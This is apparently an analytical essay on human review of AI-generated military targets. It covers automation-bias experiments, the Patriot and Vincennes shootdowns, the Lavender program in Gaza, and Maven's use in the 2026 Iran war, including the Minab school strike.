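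The plan would help investigators because each cell would have a named author, a rating and a time. They could then check whether the commander had rated the cell correctly and whether the drone had qualified for its certificate. The plan also resembles the no-fire areas that artillery officers already draw.

Like those areas, the map can go out of date. Suppose the town's residents fled in early April and the staff rated it as empty. When the clinic opens, the drone is still fully authorized to attack there until the rating expires. A six-hour limit would prevent this if someone checked the town again before renewing the rating. An officer who renewed forty cells with one click would update their timestamps without adding any new information. Carey expects AI to draft these maps eventually, with people making the final designation, which could move the triage trap from the target list to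 the map.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a test that helps to compare the four places. *Meaningful human control* (2021) explains the test's two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the test for scientific research, describes the second, tracing, as a link between the way the system decides and the technical and moral understanding of relevant people.

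Neither condition requires a person to press the final button. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that this kind of control is often indirect and can run through a chain. A commander's rule could meet the standard if it made the weapon respond to the right facts, while an officer's approval could fail to meet it. In the example, the fact that matters most morally is that people are now receiving medical care in the building.

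| Decision | Tracking: would the clinic stop the attack? | Tracing: who understands enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and area | Only if the rules demand recent evidence of military use, or expire in time | The commander, if aware of what the system can't detect |
| Target list | Only if someone reviews the entry after the brigade leaves | The analysts know why they listed the building, but may not know when the strike will happen |
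| Single approval | Yes, if the officer sees evidence of the clinic and has time to act on it | The officer, if the file shows its sources and their dates |
| Stop after launch | Yes, if the clinic is visible and the link holds | The operator sees the scene, but may not know why the building is a target |

For a planned strike on a building, the approval of that individual strike matters most. It is the last chance to compare the original reason for the attack with a current picture and still have time to investigate. The approval depends on earlier work, because an officer can't take into account a clinic that the analysts or the software left out. The officer's name on the order also doesn't satisfy the tracing condition if the officer doesn't know how old the information is.

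When a drone must search beyond radio range, the decision to launch matters most, and control of the strike depends more on the rules and the map. Such a launch comes closest to passing the test when the area is small, the time is short and the drone can detect what makes its targets military. It is furthest from passing in a town, where a building's use can change without any sign the drone could recognise.

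*Meaningful human control* points out that the test's two conditions are high-level requirements and that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. Two armies could therefore agree that an officer must be able to respond to the clinic and still disagree about whether a day-old photograph is recent enough.

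## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

An officer with a current picture of the clinic can call off the strike only if they notice that the approved target is wrong. Psychologists have studied how often people notice such errors, mostly by testing students, radiologists and airport screeners. Experiments on military targeting are few and recent. Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons since the 1980s, and their worst failures provide evidence from real operations.

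### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar in age and education, they included only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets took the test in May 2025 and the public in 2022.

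Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft. Each participant gave an answer, received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then keep or change the answer.

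The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through them, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In some rounds there was no advice, and the first answer was final.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
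| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of adopting wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets' rate is still lower. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to either group. The cadets did respond to how well tested the adviser was said to be, so an army can make its officers more trusting by telling them that a system has passed its tests. That trust is sensible if the description is true.

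To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, so the last row of the table is more useful, because it comes from a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong AI advice. In that model, cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in twelve.

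The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds may not have fully measured the cadets' skill. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later.

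Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice from the AI, cadets in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine even when it is reliable. The figures are probably too high, because the measure counts anyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include many cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

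The public's answers came from an earlier and larger study. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same test to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in the practice rounds.

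Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. The result is a reason not to rely on a short introductory course. But switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the 25 per cent is not an error rate. Few participants were also near the top of the scale for AI background.

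### Soldiers who trusted the software less

*Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), describes a larger military study. The researchers copied the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

In Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found "no evidence of automation bias". According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led participants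 to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. A reviewer who approves fewer of the machine's targets overall will reject some farmers' lorries and some real launchers, without necessarily being better at telling them apart. The extra detail also made people more willing to approve the software's targets, which is an improvement only if the targets were correct.

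Civilian experiments have often found more deference. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, participants used scan results to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody in the unaided group chose person C. Of those told that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent agreed, more than chose anyone else, and one explained that advanced AI "cannot be wrong".

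*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. The researchers showed people a model's two best answers to 122 items on which it had low confidence, where human judgement would be most useful. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong and people needed to correct it, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

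The results may differ partly because the participants had different means of checking the machine's answers. The cadets had a guide to wing shapes, whereas people who had to spot a terrorist from a scan had little to check the AI's answer against. The stakes may matter too, since the Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the software when many civilians might die. An analyst who has only a blurred video is in a situation more like the terrorist experiment than the cadets' easy rounds.

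### Why a reliable machine is hard to check

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when the analyst accepts that the lorry is a launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the officer doesn't ask about a clinic because the screen doesn't show one. The West Point experiment could detect only errors of commission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer unprompted.

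Such trust is often reasonable. If a program has been right 200 times in a row, an analyst who doubts its 201st answer will probably be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention to a machine, even one they distrust. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested its Autopilot driving software and reported growing so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a 2026 study of visual search, links this kind of inattention to rare targets. When targets were rare, people answered faster and were more likely to miss them.

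The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. An analyst who checks a program's labels has a similar task, because the targets are wrong labels and they are rare.

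*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a study that used a simulated search for explosives, gives two likely reasons. People who expect to find nothing want stronger evidence before they report something, and they stop looking sooner. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combine earlier experiments to study the first reason, which they call a shift in criterion. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained professionals such as radiologists and American airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, and describes it as difficult to reduce.

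Reviewers can therefore get worse at catching a program's mistakes as the program improves. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to target review. If half of a program's 1,000 labels were wrong, the reviewer would miss 35 of the 500 mistakes. If 1 per cent were wrong, the reviewer would miss three of the ten. The reviewer would be about four times as likely to miss any particular mistake with the more accurate program. Far fewer mistakes would get through, so this is no reason to prefer a bad program, but a reviewer who caught 93 per cent of an old program's mistakes may not do as well with a new one.

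The gain in safety can also disappear if the army uses the better program to attack more targets. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI in fields where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). The paper also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. A targeting staff cannot easily pay analysts more for each mistake they find, especially if nobody learns about the ones they miss.

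### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in a week and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the mistakes lets 15 through, and one who catches 30 per cent lets 35 through. The table shows other arrangements, with invented catch rates.

| Arrangement | Wrong nominations | Caught | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attentive reviewer | 50 | 35 | 15 |
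| One inattentive reviewer | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Better software, inattentive reviewer | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Second reviewer with separate evidence, who catches 70% of the rest | 50 | 45 or 46 | 4 or 5 |
| Second reviewer with the same evidence, who makes the same mistakes | 50 | 35 | 15 |

In the third row, the new software makes 60 per cent fewer mistakes than the old software, but the result is almost the same as with the old software and an attentive reviewer. Judging by the error rate alone, the army would have expected a much larger improvement.

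The last two rows show why a second signature may add little. The 15 remaining mistakes are the ones that fooled the first reviewer. If the drone video makes irrigation pipe look like a launcher, a second analyst watching the same video will probably see a launcher too. Mistakes are also rarer for the second reviewer, at 15 of at most 965 nominations, or about 1.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the first.

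*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label data for AI, explains that adding reviewers removes random errors because different people make different ones. But the prevalence effect is systematic, so people who see the same share of rare cases in similar conditions tend to miss the same things. A second reviewer with separate evidence is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

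Reviewers also reject correct nominations. If the attentive reviewer turned down 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones, 95 real targets would escape or be left for later. A commander would notice those losses much sooner than the 35 mistakes the reviewer caught, and might press for quicker approvals.

Lack of time limits what either reviewer can do. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 reviews take 167 hours, or about a week of one analyst working day and night. Some reports from Gaza have described reviews of 20 seconds, and at that rate 1,000 would take less than six hours.

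### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In air defence, the person can often only veto an engagement, and has a few seconds to do so. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. On 24 March 2003 it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system queried the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder and got no reply, and the crew launched. On 2 April Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F-18. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot noticed that a Patriot radar had locked on to the F-16 and destroyed the battery.

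Bode and Watts note in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. The system classified aircraft and missiles unreliably, and people knew this beforehand. A 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision on the Tornado.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would not have prevented all of the Patriot incidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of them the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. They quote a later researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with badly trained operators is in effect fully automatic.

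Much of the crews' trust in the Patriot came from the Army. Officially, the Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991, although a congressional investigation later put its overall success at under 9 per cent. Over the next 12 years the Army cut crew training and used less experienced operators. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training consisted largely of drills in reacting quickly, which gave operators little basis for doubting a symbol on the screen.

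After the shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the Air Force before firing. According to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the Army, this remedy "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask first.

### The Vincennes, 1988

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made what looks like the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, they mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to fire first.

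The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Bode and Watts trace this error partly to how the system displayed its information. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the captain didn't know. The old number now belonged to a US Navy jet landing on an aircraft carrier, so anyone who looked up 4474 would have found a descending military aircraft. The officer responsible for air defence could have checked the altitude but did not.

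Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as a failure to trust a machine that was right, and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Bode and Watts, who cite the Pentagon's investigation, report that Aegis could not distinguish types of aircraft and that people had to judge this themselves. In both accounts, the altitude on the display was correct. The crew therefore seem to have misread the system under stress rather than overruled it, and more trust in automation might not have helped.

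The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. The Sides did not have Aegis. This is only one comparison, and the Sides was not in the gunfight, but it shows that a person could have reached the right answer from the available data.

### Two services and 28 systems

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities but the services used them differently. The Army preferred to run the Patriot automatically, while the Navy had several trained sailors identify each contact. The sailors could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at the contact.

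The comparison supports the researchers' conclusion that an organisation's training and rules can create or reduce automation bias. It can't show which service's practice is safer, because it covers only a handful of disasters from different wars. The Navy's caution also had limits, since the same manual required the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

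More human control isn't always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But a launch is a narrow, repeatable task that engineers can test many times, while deciding whether an unknown aircraft is hostile is much more open-ended.

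Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. In automatic mode, many short-range systems can reportedly go from detecting a target to firing at it in about six seconds, and Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten. The researchers argue that an operator can't deliberate in that time, and that decades of such practice have made a minimal human role seem normal.

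Their evidence on speed is suggestive but indirect. They rely on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and describe their entries as indicative. An operator may also have more time than a system's fastest reaction time implies, since the crew may have watched an aircraft for several minutes. A catalogue of what systems can do doesn't show how often people use a veto correctly.

Bode and Watts's account of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows that a crew can lack time even when the weapon fires only on their command. In January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down the airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said they had mistaken it for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this suggests manual operation, because the software would not have classified an airliner that way. The crew had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise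 missiles. They had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and they tried to get permission from their superiors but could not reach them.

Bode and Watts object to blaming such disasters on "human error", because the design of the systems and the crews' orders made the task nearly impossible. They argue that operators need to know how a system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the wider situation, and be able to question what the system proposes. The Tor-M1 crew lacked a full picture of civilian air traffic, so even a careful operator would have struggled. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available, and better training or a clearer display might have been enough.

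### From the laboratory to a war

The West Point experiment probably made mistakes easier to catch than they are in a headquarters. About half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants a reason to stay alert, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. In the rounds that measured automation bias, every participant could check the answer. The same cadets might accept far more than one in twelve of the wrong recommendations if they were at the end of a ten-hour shift, using software that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

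In other respects a headquarters might do better. The cadets had seconds to look, no colleagues to ask, and no experience with the adviser. Staff who have used a program for months may learn that it confuses pipe with launch tubes, provided somebody tells them when it gets a target wrong.

High stakes could make people more careful or less careful. The Israeli participants became more cautious about the software when a strike might kill many civilians, whereas the crew of the Vincennes fired when they believed they were about to die. Perhaps people take more care when the danger is to others than when it is to themselves, but no experiment described here tested this. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security asked whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because researchers were watching. They may have, and Shereshevsky himself describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

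The prevalence effect is the laboratory finding most likely to carry over to target review, because researchers have also found it in trained professionals whose mistakes can be fatal. The size of the effect may not carry over, because Wolfe's miss rates of 7 and 30 per cent come from people searching for objects in pictures, while an officer who reviews a target file also reads reports, compares dates and talks to analysts.

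These tests don't cover some kinds of failure. Participants see the aircraft and the recommendation, so they at least have a chance to disagree. In the triage trap that Talbert described in War on the Rocks, the software has already removed the evidence that would have made them disagree. A short survey also can't measure how years of relying on software affect a person's judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling" for the worry that soldiers who seldom make hard ethical decisions may lose the ability to make them.

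Almost all of these experiments also test people one at a time. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, in which case the error comes from senior officers, even if the operator is careful. They suggest experiments with whole teams. A cadet who rejects a wrong answer while working alone at a laptop might still approve it in a headquarters where the commander wants forty more targets by evening.

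## What did human review amount to in Gaza and in the Iran war?

Israeli intelligence officers have described working in that kind of headquarters during the war in Gaza, with superiors shouting at them for more targets. Their accounts, and the Israeli military's denial, are the most detailed public evidence of how people review machine-generated targets in wartime. Outsiders know much less about the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, although it moved faster and hit a school on its first day.

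### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of a program called Lavender. Its reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The AI Incident Database preserves the text as *‘Lavender’* (2024).

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program had learned from data on known members and looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, lists clues that such a program could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. People who scored above a threshold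 became potential targets, with 37,000 marked at the system's peak. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked these targets and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. For a suspected junior militant, the remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no female members. An officer called B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human". An estimate of civilian harm came afterwards. Before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli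 AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

Checking that the target was male could not catch the mistake B. called the most common. A militant would give his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and Lavender would mark the new owner. Since the new owner was also male, a reviewer could have listened to his voice for ten minutes and still approved him. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had also looked at other evidence.

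If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would have included about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. The true number may have been higher. The 90 per cent refers in one passage to affiliation with Hamas and in another to membership of its armed wing, and Hamas also ran ministries whose staff were generally civilians. The army also lowered the threshold at times. B. said that on days without enough targets it attacked people with lower scores, and that when it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to include police officers and civil defence workers. A test of one sample is a poor guide to the accuracy of a list made with a lower threshold.

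In the officers' account, people made many decisions, but mostly for the whole list at once. They accepted the error rate, chose the threshold and fixed how many civilians an attack on a junior militant could kill. Two officers put that limit at 15 or 20 in the first weeks, and B. said it fell to five for a time before rising again. An American general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State said the limit for a low-level commander there was typically zero. A fixed limit saves time because nobody has to weigh a particular man's military importance against the lives of his family, which is the judgement that proportionality requires.

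Not all of these decisions came from senior commanders. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

B. defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, an argument much like Ronald Arkin's case for robot soldiers. Another officer, D., thought the rules on civilian deaths were so permissive that they had an element of revenge. If D. was right, Lavender's lack of emotion did little to protect civilians, because the system was applying limits that angry people had chosen.

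### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the report. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. The IDF (2024) described its procedure more fully in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. A target has to pass three people:

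1. An intelligence analyst examines the tool's suggestion and the sources behind it, and decides whether the person or building meets the legal definition of a target.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the target.
3. An operational commander decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the civilian harm and military advantage expected from that particular strike.

The procedure also covers Habsora, or the Gospel, a tool that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. Neither tool's output may be the sole basis for a target.

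Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF's statement mainly describes its rules, while the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them partly compatible and concludes that the real dispute is over the checks that follow the machine's first look. The IDF strongly denies that its tools select targets autonomously, but the officers complained that the person who approved each name had no duty to look any further. If no one checked how the analyst had reached the decision, a file with three signatures would satisfy the IDF's description even if the first came after 20 seconds.

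The accounts contradict each other on other points. The IDF says that it never assesses civilian harm by category, while the officers described one allowance for all junior militants. The IDF also denies that it tries to predict who is a terrorist, which seems inconsistent with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. The IDF may have meant a different system, or may not regard such a ranking as a prediction.

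Calling Lavender a database, as an Israeli spokesman did, doesn't settle much either. Space War pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets.

Later evidence has confirmed the officers' account of the casualty limits better than their account of the reviews. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* summarises a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which found that within hours of the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military had begun to permit strikes on fairly low-level Hamas members that could harm up to 20 civilians. Country News reported that the military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said it had kept to the law. This does not prove that reviews took 20 seconds, because an army can have a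 high casualty limit and still examine every target carefully.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF responded, according to the NZ Herald, that such tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Outsiders can't properly test either side's claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, judged in mid-2024 that the tools had served speed more than accuracy, but warned that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

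It is also unclear how long the army relied on 20-second reviews. One of the officers, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. But other officers said that the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks in, which would leave little or no overlap. Abraham later said, in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that checking that the target was male was the only supervision for many months. Depending on who is right, such reviews may have preceded a few strikes or thousands.

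### Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, calculated that in the first four days they together struck targets at more than twice the rate Israel had in Gaza. Israel announced that it had struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days there, or about 478 a day.

The American part of the campaign relied on Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven began as an effort to recognise objects in drone footage, much of which analysts had no time to watch. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says it now takes in data from more than 150 kinds of sensor, classifies people, vehicles and equipment, and nominates targets. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to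 the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing the Washington Post, adds that Maven supplied coordinates and ran with Anthropic's model Claude.

Maven is also a general tool for handling military data. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). By then, more than 100,000 personnel used it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Saying that a strike "used Maven" could therefore mean that software proposed the target, or only that a planner looked at a map.

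American officials have described the human role in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". There seems to be no public American account of these strikes as specific as the IDF's three steps, and no American officer has told reporters how many seconds a review took. The doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 has not been published, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed.

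### Five thousand targets a day

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military. They told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that large language models then raised it to 5,000. Hvylya, citing a WIRED extract from Manson's book, describes these as targets that American forces were "hitting".

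The figure of 5,000 targets a day can't describe the strikes in Iran, because at that rate US forces would have struck 190,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon's own total for that period, as Breaking Defense reported, was 13,000, an average of about 342 a day. Software may process a target by detecting an object, ranking it and matching it to a weapon, but a person may then reject it, save it for later or never get to it. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, which *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says is ten times what was possible before Maven.

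The difference affects the reviewers' workload. Reviewing 5,000 nominations would take about 28 hours at the 20 seconds each that B. described, and about 833 hours at ten minutes each. The table also shows how many people working 12-hour shifts would be needed.

| Targets to review in a day | 20 seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (reported processing rate) | 28 hours, 3 people | 833 hours, 70 people |
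| 1,000 (struck on the first day) | 6 hours, 1 person | 167 hours, 14 people |
| 342 (struck on an average day) | 2 hours, 1 person | 57 hours, 5 people |

Seventy trained reviewers would be a serious commitment, but giving every nomination a ten-minute review is unnecessary if most never lead to an attack. Fourteen people could have spent ten minutes on every target struck on the first day, so if the United States did rely on 20-second reviews, the number of strikes didn't force it to. This calculation leaves out urgent targets, which arrive in bursts and may not allow time for a ten-minute review. Ten minutes may also be too short, because finding out who uses a building may require new images or a call to someone who knows the town.

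Fast processing can also give a staff a reason to accept weaker targets, because the good ones run out while the software keeps generating others. In July Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources. B. had described the same problem in Gaza, where he said the army responded by lowering the threshold. Nothing public shows that American commanders did the same.

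### The school in Minab

On 28 February a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

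Published death tolls differ. In March, UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. In April, the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote of at least 175. The most recent figure, from 26 November, is 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives this figure without attributing it to anyone, so it is hard to know whether the lower number is a correction or the result of a different way of counting.

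The mistake may have come from an old target file. A file from before 2013 would have correctly shown the building as part of a naval base. By 2026 the building had been outside the perimeter for at least nine years, and anyone who compared the file with a recent satellite image could have seen the wall. O'Connor reports that accounts of the strike have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

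Maven helped the United States strike targets that day, but AI's part in the strike on the school is still uncertain. Maven may have proposed the building as a new target, or ranked an entry that analysts had made years earlier and nobody had updated. Or people may have picked the target themselves and used Maven only to coordinate the attack. An officer reviewing the strike would have needed to ask different questions in each case.

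The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that the investigation had found the United States responsible. By July the results were still secret and the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

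At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses discussing AI targeting in general said that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Speed or old data?

Some observers blame the speed that AI made possible. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' fears that human oversight in Iran was becoming a rubber stamp. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate, so "mistakes will be made". He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does most of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

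*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, examined the first American uses of Maven in Somalia, an earlier campaign. It found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm, which rose after the software arrived. That counts against the claim that AI makes targeting safer, but it doesn't prove that Maven caused the rise.

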